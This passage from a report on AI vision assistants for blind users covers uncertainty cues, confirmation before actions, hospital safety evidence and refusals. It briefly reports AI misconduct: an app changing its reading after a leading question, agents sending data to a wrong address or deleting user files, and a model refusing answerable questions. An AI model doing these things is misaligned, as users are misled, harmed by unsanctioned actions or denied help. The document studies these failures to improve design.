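Several participants in the Maryland study wanted an overview first, with details on request. One woman tried to read a large restaurant menu, but the app kept leaving out sections. She suggested that it list the sections and then ask which one she wanted. That would save time and help her catch omissions, because she would know which sections to expect. Another participant, the lawyer, wanted a "hurry button" that would shorten the answer to something like "no stain".

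The assistant can give an overview before the exact words, as long as the overview describes the document without interpreting it. For example, the assistant can say "Pharmacy label, six lines, one of them unreadable" so that the user knows what to expect. This doesn't replace any of the instructions. The assistant can then read the important details word for word and leave out the manufacturer's address unless the user asks for it.

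Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer's prototype stores detailed records of a document without making the reader hear all of them. A large model prepares the records in advance, and a small model on the reader's laptop uses them to answer questions. In early tests, the four small models they tried sometimes gave wrong or incomplete answers or ran out of time, even with the records available. A vision assistant could avoid some of these errors by storing an exact transcript and reading the relevant line aloud instead of having a model reword it.

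A follow-up question that suggests an answer can make the reply harder to trust. In the Maryland study, Be My AI told a man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. He asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" and the app changed its answer. The new price was far more believable, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the app had looked at the picture again or just agreed with him. Asking it to "read the price again, digit by digit" would have been better, because that request doesn't suggest an answer.

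### Hearing where several readings differ

Many blind people already compare answers from different apps, which takes time. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes the comparison for them. It had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describe a picture three times each. Another model then merged the nine descriptions into one that kept their differences, for example by giving a table "a marble or glass or wood top". It also wrote a short summary of where the descriptions agreed, where they disagreed and what only one model mentioned.

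Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, tried the tool on nine difficult pictures, including blurred photos, charts and pictures that raised questions of taste. Each person got one description per picture for three of them, a list of all nine descriptions per picture for another three, and the merged text with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed wrong, impossible to verify or a matter of opinion.

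| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims caught | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants caught nine times as many wrong claims with the merged version as with a single description. False alarms rose much less, so a larger share of the objections were justified. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description.

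The comparison makes the tool look better than it is, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. Some of the 63 were errors that a person with a single description would never have heard. The table doesn't give a catch rate because it doesn't show how many errors each version contained.

The fall in the reliability ratings is also hard to interpret. Lower trust was appropriate for these pictures, which Chen and colleagues chose for their difficulty. But a good tool should lower trust in wrong answers without lowering it in right ones, and the study didn't include easy pictures to test this. A user who hears disagreements about every soup tin may start to ignore them, or give up on an assistant that is usually right.

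Participants based 112 of their 118 objections to the merged version on differences between the descriptions, so they would probably miss an error that all the models shared. The merged version might even make such an error more convincing, since one woman felt "pretty secure" about points all the models agreed on. Conversely, one participant distrusted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

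Thirteen of the 15 people said that the list of nine descriptions contained too much information, and 11 ranked the short summary as their favourite. For a medicine label, an assistant could shorten the summary further by leaving out the colour of the cap and reporting only disagreements about important details: "Two readings of the strength were 2.5 milligrams, and one was 25." The user then knows which part of the label to check.

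### Percentages, hedges and alternatives

People disagree about how an assistant should express uncertainty. Chen and colleagues offered participants four ways of presenting the variations. Five preferred to see which models were behind each version, four preferred percentages, four preferred no indication of support, and two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported", which several others found ambiguous or confusing.

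Percentages sound more precise, but the listener needs to know what they measure. In Chen's tool, "marble (56%)" meant that five of the nine descriptions had called the table top marble, but many people would hear it as a 56% chance that the table top was marble. "Five readings out of nine" is longer but harder to misunderstand.

Alharbi's interviewees also disagreed about confidence ratings. One thought that an 80% rating for a scanned document would be a useful sign that they should find someone to read it. Another objected that the software was "relying on its own measurements" and couldn't determine its accuracy without the original document. This objection is strong against a model's stated confidence, which is often badly calibrated, but weaker against a figure that developers have obtained by testing the app on similar photos with known text.

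A single confidence rating for a whole document is of little use. If an assistant reads 98% of the characters correctly on a 500-character label, it gets ten wrong, and one of those could be the decimal point in the dose. The assistant should therefore say which particular details it is unsure of.

Listeners notice hedged wording, such as "this appears to be", which prompted five of the 24 objections that Chen's participants made to single descriptions. But they may also take its absence as a sign that a description is reliable. One woman considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although the chart was one of the pictures that caused the most factual errors. If a model hedges routinely and sounds certain when it is wrong, its wording will mislead the people who listen most carefully. Designers could instead use a few fixed phrases,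 such as "clear", "partly readable" and "unreadable", and test whether each one corresponds to a different error rate.

Naming the alternatives is often the most useful approach. If the first digit on a box of amitriptyline is smudged, the assistant could say "25 or 75 milligrams". Someone who has taken 25 mg tablets for years can probably tell which is right, and someone with a new prescription at least knows which number to ask the pharmacist about. The true strength might be neither, so the assistant should also say that the first digit is unclear.

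A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it. If an AI tells a pharmacist that it is unsure about a tablet, the pharmacist can look more carefully and would probably be more likely to notice a wrong one. A blind user who hears the same warning needs another way to check, so the warning may help her less.

Few users get such information now. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a December news item, reports that a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial products don't indicate how reliable each answer is. Alharbi and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial apps lacked confidence ratings. Be My AI comments on some bad photos, but the user can't tell from those comments whether it read the dose correctly.

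Live video makes this harder because it leaves little time to speak. Chen and colleagues suggest using a higher pitch or a softer voice for doubtful claims. That would be quick, but users would have to learn what the sounds meant. One participant had struggled to interpret the tones that Seeing AI uses to indicate brightness, and strongly preferred words.

### Evidence a blind reader can use

A chatbot can support its answer with a citation or a cropped picture of the relevant line. This protects sighted users well because they can read the line without relying on the model. If the chatbot answers 25 mg and the picture shows "2.5 mg", a sighted user can quickly see the mistake.

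A blind user can't read the cropped picture. She could ask the assistant to read it, but the same model may well make the same mistake. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer acknowledge a similar problem with their prototype, which gives references for its answers. They haven't shown that opening a data record or going back to the original PDF is a practical way for a blind person to check an answer. The links in the prepared document lead to descriptions that the model wrote, so following one may only repeat the error in different words.

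A cropped picture of the line is still worth providing. Someone with low vision may be able to read it by enlarging it, and a user who asks a sighted person for help can show them one line of a letter instead of the whole page.

Blind users need evidence that they can feel, hear or compare with something they know. One of Chen's participants said that if one model called a medicine bottle square and another called it round, he could hold the bottle to tell which was right, and would then distrust the other. That is reasonable, but a model that gets the shape right could still misread the medicine's strength.

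European Union law requires the name of a medicine to appear in braille on its outer packaging. An assistant that reads the name from such a box can tell the user to compare it with the braille. A user who reads braille can then catch a wrong name without relying on the photo.

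## Asking for explicit confirmation before acting

Some vision assistants offer to act on what they read, for example by setting a dose reminder or ordering a refill. A wrong reading can then do harm even if the user does nothing further. With explicit confirmation, the assistant waits to act until the user deliberately approves a stated reading or action. How well this protects the user depends on what the assistant asks them to approve and what they already know.

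### Approving the reading and approving the action

Suppose an assistant reads the label on a bottle of tablets and asks, "Shall I set a reminder to take one tablet at 6 pm?" If the user says yes, she approves both the reminder and the assistant's reading of the dose and time, but she may have thought only about whether she wanted a reminder.

The cards in Jayaraman's prescription app merge the two. The user either turns a card into a reminder or dismisses it, and a dismissal could mean that the card is wrong or that the user doesn't want a reminder. Jayaraman didn't evaluate the interface, so the study doesn't show how many wrong cards users would catch.

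Approving a reading protects the user only if she knows something the model doesn't, such as the dose she has taken for years.

Approving an action is easier because the user knows what she wants, such as whether she meant to spend $40 and who should receive her letter. But she can judge the action only if the assistant states it in full, including the amount, the recipient, the date and whether she can undo it. If the assistant only asks "Shall I send it?", she can't catch a wrong address.

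Approving an action also doesn't correct a misreading. A woman may want to order 10 mg tablets because her assistant misread "1 mg" on a label as "10 mg". The assistant should therefore confirm the reading first and ask about the action separately.

### Five ways to ask

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | "I'm setting a reminder for half a tablet at 6 pm." | The action goes ahead if the user misses the sentence |
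| Yes or no | "The label reads 2.5 milligrams. Is that right?" | "Yes" takes no thought |
| Choice | "Is the strength 2.5 or 7.5 milligrams?" | The right answer may not be on the list |
| Re-entry | "What strength do you expect?" | It takes longer, and the user may not know |
| Delay with undo | "I'll send this at 5 pm unless you cancel." | The user may not notice the mistake in time |

With implicit confirmation, silence counts as approval. This is enough for a timer or a shopping list, which the user can easily change.

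Asking the user to choose between possible readings makes her listen to the alternatives, and she can't answer with a reflexive "yes". This suits text with two plausible readings. If the assistant is fairly sure of one reading, inventing an alternative just to test her would confuse her.

With re-entry, the assistant should ask the user what strength she expects before it reads the strength aloud, so that her answer comes from her memory or her doctor's letter. If she hears "7.5 milligrams" first, she will repeat 7.5, which shows only that she heard it. The assistant should also save its own reading before it asks, and ordinary software should compare that reading with her answer. Otherwise the model might change its reading to match hers, as ChatGPT did with the grapefruit spray.

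A delay is useful when new information is likely to arrive, such as a call back from the pharmacy, but not after the user has swallowed a tablet. Some payments also can't be recalled, so an app shouldn't offer an undo that only cancels its own record of the payment.

### Clicking or re-entering in a hospital

The best evidence on these forms comes from hospitals, where a doctor with several records open can easily order a medicine for the wrong patient. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted such mistakes in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* by searching for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, quickly cancelled and then placed for another. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were genuine wrong-patient orders.

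They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to verify them. The third had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen.

Clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Even with re-entry, more than half of the events still occurred.

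The measure counts only mistakes that the clinician noticed and corrected, so the trial can't show what happened to the ones nobody noticed. Unnoticed mistakes are the most dangerous, both for hospital patients and for blind people at home.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a project in which doctors had to enter a patient's initials and birth year. Wrong-patient events fell by 35% in eight weeks. Some doctors told the project team that the request made them notice they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some of the benefit comes from stopping to think about who the patient is, rather than from the typing itself.

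Stopping to confirm takes time. In the emergency department, re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session at first and 4.0 seconds for doctors who were used to it.

### When people stop noticing warnings

People who see the same warning many times tend to stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. They are especially likely to do this when a confirmation appears before every action, since the right answer is almost always "yes".

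One hospital study tracked a confirmation screen long enough to look for habituation. The Hospitalist's *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) describes a screen that Green and colleagues introduced in five New York emergency departments. It showed the patient's name, birth date and record number, and doctors couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still 25% below the original rate two years later. Most of the benefit lasted, and the small loss could reflect habituation, staff turnover or chance.

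NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders initially fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but that preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time.

A cue that doesn't interrupt anyone may avoid this problem. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photo, which required no extra clicks from doctors. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between patients with and without photos may explain part of the result. A blind user might benefit similarly from recording a short voice note, such as "my blood thinner, half at six", when a pharmacist identifies each medicine. The app could play the note whenever she orders or logs that medicine, though nobody appears to have tested this.

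Safeguards can also fail when people bypass them. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, warn that staff can satisfy the system by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. A blind man who has to scan his tablets every night could likewise keep an old box and scan that instead.

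### Five warnings before a death

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ordered Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. A nurse typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet but didn't find Versed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another NMBA Accident* (2018) explains that the cabinet searched by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. The nurse then used an override that gave her access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles people need to breathe. The woman died the next day.

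Court documents show that the nurse overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups, according to Michigan Public (2022). The drug's form was another clue, since vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid and Versed is already a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but didn't recheck the name, and she wrote "Versed" on the bag she put it in.

She may not have been unusually careless. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she told the state nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* adds that she said this patient's care had required at least 20 overrides in three days. She was on trial and had a reason to emphasise this,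 but another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, also testified about delays at the cabinets and the use of overrides. If her account is right, staff had to dismiss the warning routinely to do their jobs.

At least one warning was also poorly worded. It reminded the nurse that overrides were for urgent orders, and she apparently thought this one was. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that the cabinet could have required her to verify that the patient was on a ventilator or about to go on one, as anyone given vecuronium must be. The nurse knew that this patient was awake and breathing normally, so this check would have drawn her attention to a fact that was inconsistent with giving the drug.

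### More letters, or a better question

KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* identified seven other incidents since 2019 in which hospital staff typed three letters or fewer and took out the wrong drug. In one, a nurse confused the painkiller ketorolac with the anaesthetic ketamine, whose names differ at the fourth letter, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding.

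Since 2019 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) has recommended that drug-dispensing cabinets require staff to enter at least five letters of a drug's name when using an override. Its president emeritus told KFF Health News that this would almost entirely eliminate errors in selecting the wrong drug, because few cabinets hold two drugs with the same first five letters.

The first five letters of a name would be enough to tell hydralazine from hydroxyzine, which share four, but not hydroxyzine from hydroxychloroquine, which share seven. ISMP's *Call to Action* cites a study of real drug lists, in which the most similar pair of high-alert medicines on a list usually shared six letters. ISMP therefore wants software to keep prompting for letters until only one name is left.

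Longer searches can also cause problems. Staff at one hospital chain misspelt morphine as "morfine". A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. In an emergency, that delay could have done more harm than the error the rule prevents.

ISMP also recommends that staff select the purpose of a high-risk drug before they take it out. It cites research showing that a drug's purpose is the best feature for telling similar names apart. This is probably the hospital practice most worth copying at home. A blind woman may not know how to spell hydroxyzine, but she usually knows her doctor prescribed it for itching. If the assistant misreads the label as "hydralazine", a blood pressure medicine, and asks her what the tablets are for, her answer will conflict with its reading. The question wouldn't reveal a wrong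 strength, since every strength of a medicine may have the same purpose.

### From the hospital to the home

The hospital figures apply better to approving an action than to confirming that the app has read something correctly. The clinicians in the trial by Adelman and colleagues already knew which patient they wanted, and re-entry made them compare that knowledge with the open record. A user who wants to send $50 to her sister likewise knows the right amount and recipient. A user with an unfamiliar box of tablets has no such knowledge to compare with the app's reading, and typing the strength that the app has just read out won't give her any.

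Most homes also have no second check. A pharmacist or nurse may stop a doctor's wrong order before it reaches the patient, but at home the person who confirms the reading is often the one who takes the tablet a minute later.

On the other hand, reading errors are probably much more common than wrong-patient orders, so there are more for confirmations to catch. In the New York emergency departments, about two orders in 1,000 were wrong, and the screen stopped 30% of those. If an assistant misread 3% of labels and confirmation stopped 30% of the errors, it would catch nine errors per 1,000 readings. If each spoken confirmation took 20 seconds, users would spend about 37 minutes on confirmations for each error caught, compared with 90 minutes in the hospital. But the 30% figure comes from people who knew the right answer, and for a new medicine the rate could be close to zero.

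### Rules that already require a check

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, have a rule on serious mistakes. Criterion 3.3.4 covers pages where users make legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete their stored data, or submit test answers. Such a page must meet at least one of three conditions:

- The user can reverse the submission.
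- The page checks what the user entered for errors and lets the user correct them.
- The user can review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final.

Accessibility laws in the United States and the European Union make this criterion binding on many public websites. It is a good minimum for an assistant that signs documents or makes payments, but a product can meet it without catching a misreading. If an assistant misreads a bill for $1,850 as $1,350 and enters that amount in a payment form, an error check will accept it because it is a valid number. Reviewing the payment won't reveal the mistake to the user either, because she will hear $1,350 again.

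Contract law gives companies another reason to offer a review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, lets a person escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with a company's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning any goods, and not have benefited from them.

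In the European Union, the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to let consumers find and correct input errors before they place an order. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also requires the final button to make the obligation to pay unmistakable. If it doesn't, the consumer isn't bound by the order. The 2011 directive excludes healthcare, so it may not cover a prescription refill.

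These laws assume that a person makes the mistake and sees the review page. When an AI assistant fills in the form, it is unclear whether its misreading counts as the user's mistake. The assistant could also click through the review page without reading it to her. The shop would then have offered a chance to correct the error, and the user might lose her protection without ever knowing she had that chance. An assistant should therefore never approve a review page on the user's behalf.

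### How often AI agents ask

AI agents that use websites for people already ask for confirmation before some actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for an early agent of this kind, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among its safeguards. For a later product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives rates. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it finalised actions that affect the outside world, such as a purchase or an e-mail. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. For the most serious actions the rates were higher:

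| Action | Asked first |
|---|---|
| Completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Changing permissions, such as on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. But the rates measure only whether the agent asked, not whether it stated the action in full or whether users caught any mistakes. They also don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its users would soon learn to say yes without listening.

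The writer of AI Sprint, a newsletter, says he told ChatGPT Agent to find credit card details in his inbox and e-mail them back to him. The agent warned him to monitor it, then misread a G in his address as a Q and sent the details to a stranger before he could intervene. This is a single unverified report. If it is accurate, he had approved the task but not the address the agent used, and a final question that spelled out that address would have given him a chance to notice the Q.

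Newer agents can still fail to ask. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the OpenAI model deleted files in a handful of cases where users had turned off its usual restrictions. The model accidentally wiped the user's main folder while trying to change a temporary folder setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that its successor is significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions.

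Better models will reduce this problem, but a model can't be relied on to request confirmation for an action it doesn't recognise as dangerous. A safer design puts the confirmation step in ordinary software outside the model. For example, a payment function won't run until the user has approved the exact amount and recipient, however the model interprets the action. If either changes after the approval, the software should require a new one.

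### Ordering a refill

Thomas, the blind man with the bottle of warfarin, wants more tablets. His label says 2.5 mg, but this time the assistant reads it as 7.5 mg. Both strengths exist, so checking a drug register wouldn't reveal the error. A poor assistant would ask, "Shall I order more of your warfarin?" The question leaves out the strength, so Thomas would say yes without learning of the mistake, though the pharmacist might notice it.

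A better exchange would go like this:

1. The assistant saves its reading and asks, "What strength do you expect?" Thomas answers from memory that it is 2.5 milligrams.
2. "You expect 2.5 milligrams, two point five. I read 7.5, seven point five. I won't order anything until we know which is right. Shall I look up your prescription at the pharmacy?" The assistant doesn't ask Thomas to choose, because he could be remembering an old dose. He agrees to the search.
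3. "The pharmacy's record for Thomas Reed lists warfarin, 2.5 milligrams. Is that the medicine you want?" Thomas approves the medicine and the strength, which now rest on a source that doesn't depend on the photo.
4. "I haven't ordered anything yet. The order is for 30 warfarin tablets of 2.5 milligrams from Park Pharmacy. They will come to 9 Mill Road on Thursday, and your card ending 4471 will pay $12. You can cancel until 5 pm today. To go ahead, say 'Order 30 tablets'. To alter something, say 'Change'." Thomas will be away on Thursday, so he says "Change" and asks to collect them.
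5. The assistant states the whole order again, because collecting the tablets may also have changed the price or the date. Thomas says, "Order 30 tablets."
6. "Park Pharmacy has accepted your order. I have not changed your dose reminders." A reminder needs its own approval, since Thomas takes half a tablet and the order contains no instructions.

If Thomas hadn't known the strength, the assistant could have gone straight to the pharmacy's record. Pressing him for a guess would only have produced a false match or a false alarm.

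Six steps are a lot to repeat for a monthly refill. Once the pharmacy's record has confirmed the medicine's strength, the assistant can start at step 4 the next month, after mentioning anything that has changed. It should go back to step 1 if the prescription is new or the record shows a different strength.

### Signing a lease

Anna is blind, and her friend Joe has asked her to witness his lease, which arrived by e-mail as a scan. The signature line with her name is for a guarantor, not a witness. If the assistant asked only "The lease is ready. Do you want to sign?", she would have no reason to refuse.

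1. The assistant asks, "In what role do you expect to sign?" Anna says she is a witness.
2. "The word beside your signature line is 'Guarantor'. You expected 'Witness', so I have not signed." The assistant then reads clause 14 word for word: "The guarantor will pay any rent that the tenant does not pay."
3. "I can save the lease while you ask Joe or a lawyer about this." There is no option to sign at this point, because Anna has just learned that the document isn't what she thought. She calls Joe, and the landlord sends a corrected version.
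4. The assistant reads the new document from the beginning instead of relying on the old reading. "The word beside your signature line is 'Witness'. I found no clause about a guarantor. Does that match what you agreed with Joe?" Anna approves the reading.
5. "You have not signed yet. If you go ahead, I will sign as Anna Price, witness, and send the lease to Hillside Lettings. I can't take the signature back. To go ahead, say or type 'Sign as witness'." Anna does so.
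6. "I have signed as witness and sent the lease. There is a copy in your documents folder."

In step 5, Anna repeats a phrase the assistant supplied. Repeating it can't show whether the assistant read the text correctly, but it makes her state her own intention. If the phrase had been "Sign as guarantor", she would have had to say something she knew she didn't want.

Telling Anna "You have not signed yet" also has a legal purpose. Under US federal law, an electronic signature can be a sound made with the intent to sign, so if the app asks a vague question, Anna and the landlord could end up arguing about what her "yes" meant. A record of the exact questions and answers would help settle the dispute, and might help her show that she took care if she ever relied on *non est factum*. She should be able to delete the record, since it describes her finances.

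### Speech, braille and other ways to answer

Asking users to re-enter information worked in hospitals for clinicians with keyboards and ordinary screens. It could exclude some of the people who rely most on vision assistants, so the assistant needs to offer several ways to answer.

Screen-reader users often jump straight from one button to the next, so they may skip the text that explains what they are approving. A button labelled "Pay $40 to City Water" is clear without that text, but one labelled "OK" is not. The screen reader should move to the confirmation as soon as it opens, and the first button it reaches shouldn't approve the action.

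A small braille display may show only 14 to 20 characters at a time, so the amount and the recipient should come before any explanation. Braille users may type in contracted braille, in which short signs stand for common words or groups of letters, and the app has to translate this into ordinary text before it compares the answer. It should accept "2.5", "2.5 mg" and "two point five" as the same strength, because rejecting a correct answer over its format would lead people to avoid the check.

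Spoken confirmation is quick, but the app may mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", so it should repeat the digits it recognised. It should also ignore its own voice, or it could treat its own "Order 30 tablets" as the user's command and place the order. Users also need a silent way to answer, because they may not want to announce a medicine or bank balance on a bus, and because some people's speech is hard for software to recognise.

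Someone who uses a single switch or has a severe tremor can take a minute or more to type a word. Choosing from a short list is easier. Each option should require the same effort, and the assistant's reading shouldn't always come first or be selected in advance. A list protects less than asking the person to recall the answer unprompted, since someone who picks at random from three medicine strengths will match the assistant's reading a third of the time. But a list is still better than a yes-or-no question for a person who can't type or speak easily.

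Spelling is a poor test for everyone, including trained nurses, some of whom write "morfine". An app shouldn't make patients spell "methotrexate" to get a refill. A strength, a purpose or a person's role is easier to give.

Users also need enough time to undo an action. Many apps show "Message sent. Undo" for a few seconds, and the message may disappear before a screen reader has finished reading it. WCAG generally requires websites to let users turn off, adjust or extend time limits. An assistant could keep the undo option in a fixed place until the action becomes final, and tell the user when that will be.

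### When to leave the question out

Confirmation isn't worthwhile for an action that does little harm and is easy to reverse. An assistant can add milk to a shopping list and then say so. It can also write a draft or fill in a form without asking, as long as it asks before sending anything.

Under the cost rule, the assistant should also avoid asking questions the user can't answer, such as what strength a medicine is when she has never taken it. It should check the pharmacy's record instead. It may still ask her to approve the order, because she knows whether she wants it.

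Urgency can also be a reason not to ask for confirmation. Someone looking for her adrenaline injector during a severe allergic reaction shouldn't have to type its expiry date first. The assistant should name the injector at once and briefly mention any doubt about the reading.

Older US guidance advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues removed this advice after a randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit didn't reduce wrong-patient errors. Some clinicians had also started to get round the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders by word of mouth. A blind user who tires of pointless confirmation questions can avoid them even more easily, by sending the same photo to a general chatbot that doesn't require confirmation.

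## Warnings, refusals and handing over to a person

Some readings remain doubtful after every check, and the user may have nothing to compare them with. The assistant can then refuse to answer or help the user reach a person who can read the item. Companies also warn users in advance not to rely on the product.

### What companies warn against

Be My Eyes gives some of the most specific warnings. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to rely on Be My AI "for medical issues like reading a prescription dosage" or to check food for something they are allergic to. The company also tells them not to cross a street with help from the AI or a volunteer.

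Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) warns more generally that the app "is not always accurate" and that people should not use it where they could come to harm. It also makes users responsible for assessing the risk, which is hard for a blind person holding an unfamiliar bottle. Yet the app reads out dosing instructions when someone scans the barcode on certain medicines, so a user could reasonably conclude that it is suitable for medicines in general.

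Meta's *How to use detailed responses on AI glasses* warns that answers may be inaccurate and tells wearers not to use the feature as a mobility aid, but Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* advertises the same glasses with the words "Confidence in every step". Google tells people not to navigate with Guided Vision. OpenAI's warning in ChatGPT's video mode covered health and safety decisions as well as navigation, but screen readers couldn't read it.

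Warnings about legal papers are vaguer. In *Using Be My AI*, Be My Eyes asks people not to use the AI for sensitive personal or financial information, and recommends a trusted friend or relative instead. Microsoft's 2024 service agreement says the company's AI services are not "substitutes for professional advice", according to TechRadar. Meta's terms prohibit users from asking its AI for legal, medical or financial advice, according to Somantix Ledger, a website that tracks changes to such terms. These last two warnings concern advice, so it is unclear whether they apply to a tenant who only asks the AI to read the date on a court notice.

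### Whether warnings change behaviour

Many people use the products in ways the warnings forbid. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of 86 people relied mainly on AI for medicine labels. During an introductory session, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues warned participants not to base critical decisions on VisionPal alone. Participants still asked it about medicines and doses, and one tried it on a crossing light. Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence* describes Emilee Schevers, who relies on Meta's glasses to confirm traffic signals before she crosses the road.

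Neither study compared people who had received a warning with people who hadn't, so their findings don't prove that warnings have no effect. Some of the diary participants who asked about a dose may not have acted on the answer, or may have checked with a pharmacist before they took anything.

A standing warning will probably do little. It is the same for a sharp photo of a large label and a blurred photo of a small one, so it doesn't help the user judge the reading she has just heard. If the app reads her tablet labels correctly fifty times, she will probably stop taking the warning seriously.

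A warning also doesn't provide another way to read the label. Amar Latif, a Scottish television personality who lost his sight at 18, told Microsoft that asking someone about a medicine or toiletry was sometimes impractical, so "sometimes I just had to risk it." Microsoft published this to promote Seeing AI's barcode feature, but the problem he describes is real. For someone who would otherwise guess, an imperfect reading may be safer.

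Warnings can protect a company even if they don't change what users do. Under the Be My Eyes terms, users give up all legal claims over harm from Be My AI's answers. Courts may not always enforce this waiver. British law, for example, doesn't let a business exclude liability to consumers for injuries caused by its own negligence.

Be My Eyes is more realistic in one part of its terms, where it strongly urges anyone who ignores its prohibitions to have a person review the AI's answer before deciding what to do. That advice would be more useful right after the assistant reads a medicine label, with a button for calling someone, than in a long legal document.

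### Refusals in the diary study

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that VisionPal declined to answer 59 of 549 questions (10.8%). They had already judged that the photos contained enough information to answer all 549, so each refusal left the user without an answer that was available from the photo. VisionPal refused 18% of questions about text and 8% of the others.

Most of the model's refusals to read text concerned privacy, and it tended to guess at text it couldn't read. It would have been safer for the model to read the private text and to refuse to guess when it couldn't read something.

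The refusals were also inconsistent. VisionPal read out one man's salary letter but refused to read another man's envelope. It repeatedly declined to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, while two other participants got descriptions of their own appearance. One man got past the restriction by accident when his request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there".

VisionPal's developers hadn't told the model to refuse anything. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore end up with refusals it didn't choose, and these may change when it switches to a new version of the model.

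Other products also withhold visual details. Lachi, who tested Meta's glasses for Consumer Reports, found that they described a person's hair colour, facial hair and shoe brand, but not gender or race. In Illinois, Be My Eyes stopped Be My AI from describing faces because of a state law on biometric scanning. The company believed its descriptions were legal, but similar cases had cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

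### The harm from refusing

About one in six VisionPal entries (91 of 551) contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information or people's faces. An assistant that refused all of it would often fail its users, including in many of the cases where they most wanted privacy.

Refusing to read a letter does little to protect the user's privacy. When the model runs on a company's servers, the company already has the photo when the model refuses. If the letter is the user's own, the refusal only keeps its contents from her. She may then show it to a neighbour, send it to a less careful app or leave it unread. If it is a court notice and she doesn't read it, she could lose the case.

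A refusal can protect someone else, such as a flatmate whose post a blind user has picked up by mistake. But if the assistant won't read the name on the envelope, which a sighted person would see, it prevents her from noticing that the letter isn't hers.

Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest alerting the user that an address is in view, then letting her move the camera or choose to include it. This would work best if the phone itself checked for addresses before sending the photo anywhere.

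Refusing is easier to justify when the reading is unreliable and a mistake could do serious harm. If the chance of a wrong dose is above the threshold for refusing, the assistant shouldn't state a dose, but it can still read the rest of the label.

### What a useful refusal contains

A useful refusal gives the reason, what the assistant could read and what the user can do next. Suppose Thomas photographs his warfarin and light reflects off the strength. A poor refusal would be:

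> I'm sorry, but I can't help with medication information.

Thomas can't tell whether the photo was bad or the app never reads medicines, so he may take five more photos for nothing. A better refusal would be:

> I can't read the strength because light is reflecting off that part of the label. I can read the name Thomas Reed and the medicine, warfarin. You could tilt the bottle away from the light and take another photo, or I can call your pharmacy.

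The reason an assistant doesn't read something determines what is worth trying next. Another photo may help if the problem is glare, but not if the assistant is refusing because of a company policy. In that case, the assistant should tell the user so and offer to read whatever the policy allows.

The next step mustn't depend on the same bad photo. If the pharmacy's phone number is also under the glare, the assistant should use the number in Thomas's contacts.

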